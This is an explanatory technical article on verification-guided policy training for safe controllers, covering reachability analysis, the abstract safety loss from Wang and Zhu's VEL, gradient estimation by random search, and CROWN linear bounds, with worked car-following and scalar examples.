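# Verification-guided policy updates for safe control, and guarantees that rest on a learned model

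## Controllers, safety rules and verifiers

Verification-guided training is a method for building controllers that come with a proof of safety. A controller is a function that reads a machine's current situation and chooses its next action, such as how hard a car brakes. Engineers often obtain controllers by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, records a numerical reward, and shifts the controller toward the actions that earned higher rewards. The result may be a neural network that drives well in every test but fails in a situation that nobody tried. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such failure exists by calculating with whole sets of situations at once. Verification-guided training runs the verifier repeatedly while the controller is still changing, rather than only after it is finished, and uses the size of the remaining safety violation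 to determine how to change the controller's parameters.

### A car that follows another car

A car drives behind another and must not hit it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe this task with two numbers: the gap p between the cars in metres, and the relative velocity v in metres per second, which is negative when the gap is shrinking. The pair s = (p, v) is the *state*. The *action* a is a relative acceleration between −100 and 100 m/s², and a positive action means that the rear car brakes. (No ordinary car brakes at ten times the acceleration of gravity; the task is a benchmark.) The controller chooses an action ten times a second and holds it constant in between, so the next state follows from school mechanics:

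p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a,  v′ = v + 0.1a

These equations are the *dynamics*, and applying them once is a *transition*. A *policy*, the usual name for a controller in reinforcement learning, is a function π with adjustable parameters θ that maps the state to an action. The policy and dynamics form a *closed loop* because each action affects the next state, which determines the next action. A *run* is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state, and the *horizon* T is the number of steps in a run.

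The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step. In the car task, a step's reward is 10(1 − |a|/100), so gentle driving scores highest. A collision subtracts 2,000, and letting the gap grow beyond 200 m subtracts 800 and ends the run. Training looks for parameters that maximise the expected total, so it discourages collisions but does not forbid them. The five policies that Kresse and colleagues trained with this reward had collision rates of 12 to 33 percent over 1,000 sampled runs each, although repaired versions of the same policies later avoided every collision from starts drawn in the same way.

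To learn anything, the algorithm has to try actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common device is the *Gaussian policy*, which adds random noise to a computed mean:

a = μ_θ(s) + σz

Here μ_θ(s) is the mean action, usually the output of a neural network, z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the spread. The basic policy-gradient method runs this policy many times and then updates the parameters:

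θ ← θ + η · (mean over runs of Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t))

In this formula, η is a small step size, G_t is the reward collected from step t to the end of the run, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability density of the action taken. With a fixed σ, the gradient of the logarithm is (z_t/σ) ∇_θ μ_θ(s_t). If the noise added braking and the rest of the run earned a positive reward, the update moves the mean toward harder braking in that state, and a larger reward moves it further. The method learns only from sampled runs and needs no equations for the car, so a collision that occurs in none of those runs has no effect on θ.

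### Safety rules and the limits of testing

A *safety rule* defines which states are allowed. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu (2023) build such rules from linear inequalities in the state variables, joined by "and" and "or". For the car, a first rule could be p ≥ 1. A stricter rule, from the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) on an annual comparison of verification tools, requires a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. This is still a linear inequality if the state includes the rear car's speed. A rule needs "or" when a forbidden region lies in the middle of allowed ones. For example, to stay out of a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right, above or below.

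A policy obeys the rule if every state of every run obeys it, for all starting states in an agreed set and up to the horizon. Preventing violations requires reasoning about the closed loop over time, because looking only one step ahead can miss a crash until it is unavoidable. Suppose the gap is 5 m and the cars are closing at 40 m/s. The rule "no collision" still holds, but even full braking needs 40²/(2 · 100) = 8 m, so the crash is already certain and the mistake happened some steps earlier.

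One simulated collision proves that the policy is unsafe, but the absence of collisions proves much less, because the agreed set contains infinitely many starting states and any test covers finitely many. If 0.3 percent of runs ended in a crash, a thousand independent runs would still all be collision-free about one time in twenty. The crash rate also applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as those in the test. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes searching for violations, which is effective at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none, from verification, which aims at a proof across all executions.

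Wang and Zhu point out a second weakness in testing: reinforcement learning algorithms sample the state only at the start and end of each control step. Suppose two cars are 10 cm apart and closing at 5 m/s under full braking. A tenth of a second later they are 10 cm apart again, so both samples look safe even though the cars touched in between.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis tracks a whole set of states over time, rather than a single state as in a simulation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as one function g(s) = f(s, π(s)), where f is the dynamics and π is the policy. Each step of the analysis takes a box B of states and finds a new box that contains g(s) for every s in B. The first B is the box of allowed starting states. Each new box is compared with the safety rule and then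 becomes the B for the next step. A careful analysis also encloses the states that occur between two control steps.

If no box touches a forbidden state up to the horizon, the rule holds up to that point for every run, including those that nobody simulated. The list of boxes is then a *certificate*, a record that anyone can check step by step. The proof extends to all time if the boxes of one step lie inside the boxes of the step before, because no run can then leave them. In the car task of Kresse and colleagues, this always happened within 200 steps for the repaired policies.

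For example, suppose the gap is between 50 and 52 m, the relative velocity v is between −10 and −8 m/s, and the policy brakes in proportion to the closing speed, with a = −2v. The action is then between 16 and 20. The crudest method treats the ranges of v and a separately and finds that v′ = v + 0.1a lies between −10 + 1.6 = −8.4 and −8 + 2 = −6. This interval is a valid enclosure because it contains every possible new velocity, but it is wider than necessary. Substituting a = −2v gives v′ = 0.8v, which lies between −8 and −6.4. The crude method gives a wider interval because it combines the fastest closing speed with the gentlest braking, which this policy never does.

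Such a box, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones, is called an *abstract state*. Including the extra states is called *over-approximation*. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, and over-approximation makes soundness computationally practical. A box that is too large may prevent the verifier from proving that a safe system is safe, but it cannot hide a crash, as a box that omitted a reachable state could.

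The overestimate grows with each step. In the example, the true range of velocities shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, while the crude range grows by a factor of 1.2. After 25 steps, or two and a half seconds of driving, the crude box contains collisions, so the proof fails even though the true gap never falls below 45.5 m. Better verifiers track how the quantities depend on one another. The tool that Li and colleagues describe bounds each operation between linear functions. This is exact for a linear policy like this one but approximate for a neural network, so some of the error returns. The tool can also split a box into smaller ones and treat each separately.

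A failed proof therefore does not show that a controller is unsafe. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a neural network that steers a quadrotor. CORA proved the rule for the same network in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after dividing the starting set into 1,024 boxes. No future tool will remove the problem entirely, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as Kresse and colleagues note.

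Kresse and colleagues also trained a policy that steers a car around two obstacles. It produced no violation in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found an overlap with the forbidden states at the third step. Changing the steering in 39 small regions of the state space was enough to obtain a proof, and sampled runs had hardly ever visited several of those regions. The experiment does not settle whether the testing had missed rare crashes or the verifier's boxes were too large.

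### Three uses of a verifier

The first use of a verifier is to check a finished network after training. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues compare tools that work this way. In their car-following task, the gap starts between 79 and 100 m, both cars travel at a little over 30 m/s, the front car suddenly slows down, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, though one of them assumed that the network acts continuously rather than ten times a second. The networks in the comparison are small, with at most a thousand neurons. If the answer is "unknown", an engineer has to retrain the policy, or repair it region by region as Kresse and colleagues do, and then verify it again.

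A verifier can also support the controller at runtime. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) derived from a neural network a much simpler program that imitates it. For an inverted pendulum, this program is a single line, −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. A verifier can handle such a program, and it finds a set of safe states that the pendulum never leaves while the program is in control. The network controls the system as long as its proposed action keeps the system inside this set. Otherwise the simple program takes over. This arrangement is called a *shield*. For the following car, the shield would be full braking, applied whenever the network's action would use up the braking distance. Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead of typically a few percent. The network itself remains unproved,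 and the shield has to stay in place for as long as the machine runs.

The third use, and the subject from here on, puts the verifier inside training. Wang and Zhu take the worst violation over all the boxes as a loss and adjust θ with the aim of reducing it to zero. Both real danger and over-approximation can raise this loss, so training moves toward policies that are safe and that the verifier can prove safe. Seven of the 14 tasks on which Wang and Zhu tested their method needed such updates, even though the policies already performed satisfactorily in tests. Training and verifying their car-following policy this way took 196 seconds, while the final proof alone took less than 6 seconds.

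The navigation task in the 2026 tool comparison also supports this. It includes two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second. This is one task with one pair of networks, but the difference is large.

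Verifying neural networks was long too slow to guide policy updates. Wang and Zhu report that a single analysis of a small network on a two-variable task took more than 100 seconds with each of two leading tools, and every update may require several analyses. They used short programs with linear branches instead. More recently, Shen and Chou (2026) returned to networks in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, where they include a term for the reachable sets in the training loss of neural controllers.

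### Dynamics learned from data

The discussion so far assumed that the dynamics were known, which is reasonable for two points on a line. But a real car has brakes that respond with a delay, tyres that grip differently in the rain, and a driver in front whose behaviour no equation describes. In such cases, engineers record what the machine does and fit a function, often a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Zhu and colleagues already suggested inferring unknown dynamics from experiments, and Manganaris and colleagues describe several methods that learn the dynamics together with the policy, partly because a model makes formal guarantees possible. The verifier of Li and colleagues accepts either a learned f or one taken from standard equations. Shen and Chou go further and train the dynamics network itself to be accurate over many steps and to yield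 compact reachable sets.

A proof about such a learned model covers every run of the model, but the model only approximates the dynamics of the car on the road. What does the proof establish about the car, and does it still hold once further policy updates take the car into states the data never covered?

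## A safety loss computed over sets of states

A policy just trained with reinforcement learning often has no safety proof even for the model, and without one we can't assess what the proof would imply for the real system. If the verifier returns only "proved" or "not proved", the training algorithm has no direction in which to change θ.

A system with one state variable and one parameter shows why. The next state is s′ = 1.2s + a, the policy is a = −θs, every run starts with s between 0.9 and 1.1, and the safety rule requires s′ ≤ 0.8 after one step. A simple verifier, worked through below, can prove the rule once θ reaches about 0.578. Its verdict is "not proved" for every θ below that value and "proved" for every θ above it. Gradient descent moves a parameter in the direction that lowers a function, but the verdict has zero slope at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.57, so it gives no direction to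 move in, even though 0.57 is almost large enough.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (2024), Wang and Zhu give this reason for measuring how badly a policy violates the rule. In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022), Yang and Chaudhuri also replace the verdict with a number. The loss defined here comes from VEL, Wang and Zhu's 2023 system. Their 2024 system, VELM, reuses it for models learned from data.

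### The loss of a single state

Each linear inequality in a safety rule has the form A·s ≤ b, where A holds one coefficient for each state variable and b is a number. Wang and Zhu define the loss L of a state s under a rule φ by three formulas:

L(s, A·s ≤ b) = max(A·s − b, 0)

L(s, φ₁ and φ₂) = max(L(s, φ₁), L(s, φ₂))

L(s, φ₁ or φ₂) = min(L(s, φ₁), L(s, φ₂))

For a single inequality, the loss is the amount by which the state exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Written as an upper limit, the car rule p ≥ 1 becomes −p ≤ −1, so a gap of 0.4 m has a loss of 0.6. The loss for two conditions joined by "and" is the larger of their losses, since both must hold, and for "or" it is the smaller, since only one needs to hold.

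One of VEL's test systems, the Van der Pol oscillator, has two state variables and a forbidden rectangle where x₁ is between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.35. The state (−0.28, 0.3) lies inside it, 0.02 from the left edge, 0.03 from the right, 0.1 from the bottom and 0.05 from the top. A state is safe if it is beyond the left, right, bottom or top edge, so the loss is the distance to the nearest edge, 0.02.

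The loss is zero exactly when the state satisfies the rule. When the loss is positive, its size depends partly on how the rule is written, since multiplying an inequality by ten makes the loss ten times larger without changing which states are safe. If a rule limits both a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second, the choice of units can determine which violation gives the maximum.

### From one state to every run

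The loss of an abstract state S is the loss of the worst state in it:

L(S, φ) = max over all s in S of L(s, φ)

VEL's verifier, Flow*, describes sets of states by polynomials with an error interval, and VEL encloses each set in a box before it computes the loss. For a single linear inequality, the worst state in a box is at a corner, so VEL can find it without a search. That corner has the upper end of the range for every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower end for every variable with a negative one. For a rule with several inequalities, VEL finds the worst corner for each inequality separately and combines the results with max and min, as it does for a single state.

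The last maximum runs over time. If S₀, S₁, …, S_T are the abstract states that the verifier computes for the policy with parameters θ, the *abstract safety loss* is

L(θ) = max over t = 0, …, T of L(S_t, φ)

VEL's loss also includes the distance by which the last abstract state misses a goal region, so it covers both avoiding the obstacle and reaching the target. Yang and Chaudhuri add up the losses along a run instead of taking the largest, so a long violation counts for more than a brief one. The sum and the maximum are each zero only if no state violates the rule.

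Wang and Zhu prove in their soundness theorem that if L(θ) = 0, every run of the model obeys the rule up to the horizon. The proof starts from the fact that no loss is negative, so if the maximum is zero, the loss is zero at every step.

A box with zero loss contains only safe states. If the safety rule is a single inequality, zero loss means that even the worst corner of the box satisfies it, so every state in the box does. If the rule joins two conditions with "and", both have zero loss, so every state in the box satisfies both. If it joins them with "or", at least one has zero loss, so every state in the box satisfies that one. The same argument extends to longer rules, working from the innermost conditions outwards.

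Because the verifier is sound, the state of any run at step t lies in S_t. Every state of every run is therefore safe, which proves the theorem.

The same argument shows that L(θ) is never smaller than the true worst violation on the model. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on that violation, and when L(θ) reaches zero, the true violation is zero too.

### The example in numbers

The simple verifier uses plain interval arithmetic, the crude method from the car example. At θ = 0.5, with s between 0.9 and 1.1, the term 1.2s lies between 1.08 and 1.32, and the action −0.5s lies between −0.55 and −0.45. The sum lies between 0.53 and 0.87. The upper end exceeds the limit of 0.8, so the loss is 0.07.

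In reality s′ = 1.2s − 0.5s = 0.7s, which lies between 0.63 and 0.77, so the policy is safe. The value 0.87 comes from using s = 1.1 in one term and s = 0.9 in the other.

For any positive θ, the upper end of the box is 1.32 − 0.9θ, so the loss is max(0.52 − 0.9θ, 0). While the loss is positive, its slope is −0.9, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 adds 0.045 to θ at each update. The first update gives θ = 0.545 and a loss of 0.0295, and the second gives θ = 0.59 and a loss of zero. The smallest θ that passes is 0.52/0.9 ≈ 0.578. The true worst violation is max(0.52 − 1.1θ, 0) for θ up to 1.2, which reaches zero earlier, at θ ≈ 0.473.

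| θ | Largest true s′ | Upper end of the box | True violation | Abstract safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.870 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 0.58 | 0.682 | 0.798 | 0 | 0 |

For θ between 0.473 and 0.578, the violation is *spurious*, meaning that the verifier's box exceeds the limit but no run does. The update from θ = 0.5 to 0.578 therefore removed only a false alarm. The box overshoots the true maximum by 0.2θ, so the update increased this error from 0.10 to 0.116. It still worked because it lowered the whole range until the box, including the error, fit under the limit.

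The resulting policy reacts about 22 percent more strongly than safety requires. A verifier that substituted a = −θs before computing the range would have passed θ = 0.5 immediately.

### Spurious violations and the proof space

The converse of the soundness theorem fails because the boxes contain states that no run reaches. It can also fail when the boxes are perfect, because of how the loss handles "or". Treating the two conditions separately is exact for "and", because the worst case of the larger violation is the larger of the two worst cases. It can be inexact for "or", because the two worst cases may lie at different states.

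Every state in the box [−1, 1] is safe under the rule "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0", but the loss is 1. The worst violation of x ≤ 0 is 1, at x = 1, and the worst violation of x ≥ 0 is also 1, at x = −1. The loss is the minimum of these two values.

Rules that matter can have the same problem. Suppose a robot must avoid a diamond-shaped obstacle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A state is allowed if it satisfies at least one of four conditions, one for each side of the diamond. The box with x from 1 to 2 and y from −1 to 1 touches the diamond only at (1, 0), so all its states are allowed. But x + y ≥ 1 fails by 1 at the corner (1, −1), x − y ≥ 1 fails by 1 at the corner (1, 1), and the other two conditions fail by more, so the loss is again 1. Cutting the box in half along y = 0 solves the problem, because each half satisfies one of the conditions everywhere. If the obstacle is a rectangle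 aligned with the axes, no cut is needed, because a box that misses the rectangle lies entirely on one side of it.

Wang and Zhu train the policy against both real and spurious violations. They optimise it in the *proof space*, their term for the collection of shapes in which the verifier does its calculations, instead of on sampled runs. An update can therefore reduce the loss even if nobody knows whether an unsafe run, over-approximation or a state between two control steps caused the violation.

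In Wang and Zhu's oscillator task, a controller reached the target region in extensive simulations, so a search for failing runs would have found none. But the verifier's boxes kept growing, and the last one extended past the edge of the target. VEL treated this excess as a loss and reduced it to zero. On the unlimited-horizon version of the task, the whole procedure took 26 seconds, including less than two for the final proof. They acknowledge that the updates may settle at a loss above zero, which leaves the safety of the policy undecided.

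The boxes have larger errors for neural networks, but those errors are also easier to change. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures the error by *tightness*, the half-width of the smallest possible box divided by the half-width of the box from layer-by-layer interval arithmetic. A tightness of 1 means that the calculation is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is almost useless. In the scalar example, tightness is 0.07/0.17 ≈ 0.41 at θ = 0.5 and falls to 0.35 at θ = 0.578. A network has many weights, so training can also find values for them that make the errors small. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, report that interval bounds typically become quite tight after such training.

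Training can be hard to start because a network with random initial weights can have bounds so wide that the loss carries no useful information. Singh and colleagues describe a remedy from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a curriculum that begins with very small input boxes and enlarges them slowly. Shen and Chou met the same problem in control, where errors also accumulate over time. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, they found that long horizons and wide starting sets could make training unstable, and they too used a curriculum to stabilise it.

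### What an average cost leaves out

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits an average instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the standard form. Each transition has a cost C, and the policy must satisfy

J_C(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight, and d is the allowed budget. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of 200 satisfies the constraint.

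Averaging hides violations within a run as well as between runs. Under a limit on cumulative cost, a low cost at one step can compensate for an excess at another, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal policy can satisfy the limit while individual runs break the rule. A budget of zero would mostly solve this problem in theory, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, however, the average has to be estimated from a finite number of runs. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays within the limit, but it does not guarantee this for the cost of each run.

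Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose a stricter measure, the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs. Suppose 95 of 100 runs have a cost of 0, the other five have a cost of 100 each, and the budget is 25. The mean is 5, well within the budget, but the worst ten runs average 50, so the policy fails the stricter test. This measure is still an average, so it can miss one very bad run among nine mild ones.

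The abstract safety loss, by contrast, does not account for how often a violation occurs, so one that occurs once in a billion runs counts as much as one that occurs in every run. A designer who can tolerate occasional small violations cannot express that with this loss. Computing it also requires equations for the dynamics, whereas a designer can estimate an average cost from runs of a machine that nobody has modelled.

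Wang and Zhu compared VELM with MBPPO-Lagrangian, a method that limits the average violations under a learned neural model. VELM was safer during training on all ten tasks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because VELM also used a shield and a different kind of model.

### What sampled failures leave out

A closer rival to the abstract safety loss searches for the worst case by trial. The algorithm looks for a starting state from which the policy fails, adds it to the training data, and adjusts the policy to handle it. Singh and colleagues explain the relationship in terms of bounds. The worst failure found can only be as bad as the worst that exists, so this method minimises a lower bound on the true violation. *Certified training*, which differentiates through the verifier's calculation, minimises an upper bound:

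worst violation found ≤ true worst violation ≤ abstract safety loss

In the scalar example at θ = 0.45, only starting states above 1.067 break the rule. They make up a sixth of the allowed range, so ten random starts miss all of them about 16 percent of the time. The sampled loss is then zero even though the policy is unsafe. At θ = 0.5 the policy is safe and the sampled loss is zero, but the simple verifier cannot prove that the policy is safe. The samples don't show how to change θ so that the proof succeeds.

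A common compromise alternates sampling with verification. In one experiment, Kresse and colleagues retrained a controller for 1,000 gradient steps on batches of 256 samples, half from states that needed repair and half from states where the behaviour should stay the same. They then reran the reachability analysis and repeated the cycle until the proof succeeded for 50 time steps. The final proof is as valid as any other, but the verifier affects the retraining only through the samples chosen for repair.

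In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the cycle. They train a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is positive on every unsafe state and at most zero on every starting state. Wherever B equals zero, it must decrease along the system's motion, so no run can cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. Their loss adds up the worst violations of these three conditions over sets of states, and a total of zero proves that the system is safe. Two of the conditions are strict inequalities, so the loss includes a small margin for them. Without it, the loss could be zero even when B only reaches the boundary of a condition. The trained network is the certificate and the system stays fixed, but the loss has the same role as in VEL.

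Other methods mix samples and sets. Singh and colleagues describe COLT, which searches inside the verifier's shapes for points that would lead to a violation, including points that no real input produces, and trains the network to handle them. SABR computes bounds for only a small, well-chosen part of the input region. Its training loss can therefore miss violations, so zero loss does not prove that the network is safe. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable during training as long as the loss stays close to the true worst case, since a sound verifier can check the finished network. They also report that networks from certified training often have lower accuracy than other networks, because a loose upper bound penalises behaviour that was never dangerous. The 22 percent stronger reaction in the scalar example is a small case of this.

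### From image classifiers to control programs

Losses over sets of states grew out of work on image recognition. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduces DiffAI, a method for training classifiers to keep the same answer when the pixels change slightly. DiffAI encloses all permitted alterations of an image in a simple shape and passes the shape through the network. A suitable loss is the highest score a wrong class could receive minus the lowest score the correct class could receive. If this is negative, no permitted alteration changes the answer. In control, errors from one step enter the next because the controller's output affects its next input, whereas an image passes through the network only once.

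Yang and Chaudhuri extended the idea to neural networks inside ordinary programs, such as a car's controller together with the equations of motion. They found that a numerical loss, like a pass-or-fail verdict, can stay constant as the network's parameters change. In their example, x lies between −5 and 5 and a network computes y from x. The program sets z = x + 10 if y ≤ 1, and z = x − 5 otherwise. The safety rule is z ≤ 1. The branch for y ≤ 1 puts z between 5 and 15, so the worst violation is 14. That range doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the loss stays at 14 until the verifier can rule out the branch entirely. DiffAI failed to learn safe parameters for this program.

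Yang and Chaudhuri therefore weight the loss of each path through the program by the share of the box that takes it. If y can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, three quarters of that range leads to the dangerous branch, so the loss is 0.75 · 14 = 10.5. An update that moves more of the range above 1 now lowers the loss. A weighted loss of exactly zero still proves safety. But in practice they estimate the loss from a sample of paths, which may miss an unsafe path that only a very small share of the box takes.

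## Obtaining a gradient from a verifier

In the scalar example, the slope of −0.9 came directly from the formula for the upper end of the box. No such formula exists for Flow*, the verifier that VEL uses. Flow* outputs sets of states for a hundred or more control steps, but no derivatives. Wang and Zhu therefore estimate the gradient by running the verifier on slightly different policies and comparing the losses. Other researchers build the verifier from operations that machine-learning software can differentiate, so they get the derivatives along with the bounds.

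Either way, the gradient only determines which θ the verifier examines next. The proof depends on the loss that a sound verifier computes for the final θ, so a poor gradient can waste hours but cannot make an unsafe policy pass verification.

### Random search

For a policy with one parameter, two verifier runs are enough to estimate the gradient. In the scalar example, the loss is 0.079 at θ = 0.49 and 0.061 at θ = 0.51. The difference of −0.018 over a distance of 0.02 gives a slope of −0.9, as before.

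Treating d parameters one at a time would take 2d runs. VEL instead changes all the parameters at once in a random direction. It draws a vector ω of d independent standard normal numbers, verifies the policies with parameters θ + νω and θ − νω for a small ν, and multiplies ω by the measured slope. The average over N draws is

ĝ = (1/N) Σ_k [L(θ + νω_k) − L(θ − νω_k)] / (2ν) · ω_k

If the loss rises steeply along ω, that direction gets a large positive weight, so subtracting ĝ from θ moves the policy toward lower loss. Each update requires 2N verifier runs, plus one to check the current policy. The noise is added to the parameters, and the verifier treats each perturbed policy as a fixed, deterministic function, whereas a Gaussian policy adds fresh noise to every action.

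On average, ĝ equals the gradient of a blurred version of the loss:

L_ν(θ) = E[L(θ + νω)]

To see why, write u = θ + νω. This vector has a normal distribution with mean θ and spread ν, so L_ν(θ) is the integral of L(u) p(u; θ) over all u, where p is the density of that distribution. Only p depends on θ. Its gradient is p(u; θ)(u − θ)/ν², which is the same as p(u; θ) ω/ν, so

∇L_ν(θ) = E[L(θ + νω) ω] / ν

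Since −ω has the same distribution as ω, the right-hand side also equals −E[L(θ − νω) ω] / ν. The average of these two expressions is the expected value of ĝ. The derivation never differentiates L itself, so it holds even where L has a kink or a jump.

Wang and Zhu's formula divides by ν rather than 2ν, so it estimates twice the gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η. They call the estimator unbiased, which is true for the blurred loss but only approximately true for L.

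The blurring changes the slope of the loss near a kink. At θ ≈ 0.578, where the slope of the scalar loss jumps from −0.9 to zero, the blurred loss has a slope of −0.45. With ν = 0.01, the blurred loss still has a slope of about −0.01 at θ = 0.6, so the updates tend to move θ slightly past the threshold.

How many draws does a useful estimate need? If the loss is nearly linear over distances of about ν, with gradient g, then the expected squared error of ĝ is (d + 1)|g|²/N. VEL's oscillator policy is a short program with nine parameters:

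if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0 then 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35, else 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

Estimating the gradient for nine parameters with a typical error of half the gradient's length takes 40 draws, or 80 verifier runs. A small neural network for the same task, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, has 501 parameters and would need about 2,000 draws, or 4,000 runs. Wang and Zhu's use of short programs therefore reduces both the computation per verification and the number of verifications.

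They also smooth the program, so that the policy mixes the two branches instead of switching abruptly between them. The weights depend on the condition through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At the start, near x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the "then" branch has a weight of 0.0004. At the origin its weight is 0.98. Flow* analyses this mixture, so the proof covers the smoothed policy, and the machine has to run that version.

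### What random search has achieved

VEL obtained a proof on all 14 of its benchmarks. The table covers the seven that needed verification-guided updates:

| Task | Final proof (s) | Whole procedure (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, two state variables | 27.32 | 86.57 | 3 |
| B5, three state variables | 0.64 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Oscillator, unlimited horizon | 1.74 | 25.72 | 15 |
| Car following | 5.56 | 196.03 | 35 |
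| Quadrotor | 2.21 | 16.54 | 7 |
| Unicycle car | 0.75 | 16.52 | 22 |
| Cart on a spring, unlimited horizon | 0.86 | 150.86 | 175 |

The last column shows roughly how many verifications fit into the total time, assuming they ran one after another and each took as long as the final one. On that assumption, B1 and B5 needed hardly more than one update, and the total time was too short for many updates with accurate gradients on any of the seven tasks, so rough directions were evidently good enough. Wang and Zhu also repeated the training with five random seeds on six of the seven tasks, and the average loss fell to zero on each.

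Since these policies already did well in tests, the loop mostly had to remove false alarms. The experiments therefore provide less evidence about whether random search can repair a policy that actually crashes.

*Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on that point because it starts from random parameters. It also uses central differences, but measures safety differently. Its measure is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region or, if they overlap, minus the size of the overlap. A similar measure covers the goal. The alternative it offers is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that material spread evenly over one set would have to travel to be spread evenly over another. For an oscillator with a neural network controller, 9 to 12 updates led to a proof. Each update took 516 seconds with the verifier ReachNN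 and 72 seconds with POLAR. A linear controller for car following took a little over 60 updates of 6 seconds each. The printed update rule subtracts the safety gradient even though the stated aim is to increase the distance from danger, so anyone implementing the method should check the signs.

Their oscillator experiment also compares a tight verifier setting with a looser one. The tighter bounds gave better update directions, so the policy reached a proof in about 7 updates, compared with about 9 for the looser bounds. But each update took 780 seconds instead of 516, which brought the total to about 5,500 seconds, compared with 4,600.

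*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, suggests, though only in a remark, saving verifier runs by training a separate neural network to predict the safety measure from the policy's parameters and then differentiating that network. This would need enough verifier runs to train the predictor, which would have to stay accurate as θ changes.

### Differentiating linear bounds

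Verifiers for neural networks mostly use multiplications, additions and maxima, the same operations as the networks themselves. The software that trains a network can therefore also differentiate the verifier's bounds. A single backward pass gives the derivative of a bound with respect to every parameter, however many there are.

A policy with a single neuron shows how this works. A *ReLU* neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let the policy be a = −θ·ReLU(s), which pushes the state down only when s is positive. As before, the dynamics are s′ = 1.2s + a and the rule is s′ ≤ 0.8. The state s starts between −0.5 and 1. For positive s, the next state is (1.2 − θ)s. Its maximum is 1.2 − θ for θ up to 1.2, so the policy is safe once θ reaches 0.4.

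Plain interval arithmetic bounds 1.2s above by 1.2 and ReLU(s) below by 0, so s′ is at most 1.2. This bound does not contain θ, so the loss is 0.4 for every positive θ. Its gradient is therefore zero, and training cannot start.

CROWN, the method at the core of the tool that Li and colleagues describe, bounds each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the neuron's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

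αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is linear there and CROWN makes no error.

CROWN works backwards from the output. Here the output is s′ = 1.2s − θ·ReLU(s). The neuron has a negative coefficient, so an upper bound on s′ needs the lower line:

s′ ≤ 1.2s − θαs = (1.2 − αθ)s

With α = 1, the maximum over the starting range is 1.2 − θ, which is exact. Its slope with respect to θ is −1, so training now has a direction. The lower bound on s′ uses the upper line, (2/3)(s + 0.5). At θ = 0.5 the lower bound is −0.6, which is also exact, while interval arithmetic gives −1.1.

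In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this replacement layer by layer until only a linear function of the network's input remains, whose extreme value lies at a corner of the input box. To draw the two lines for a neuron, CROWN needs the neuron's l and u, which it can find by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one such pass to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

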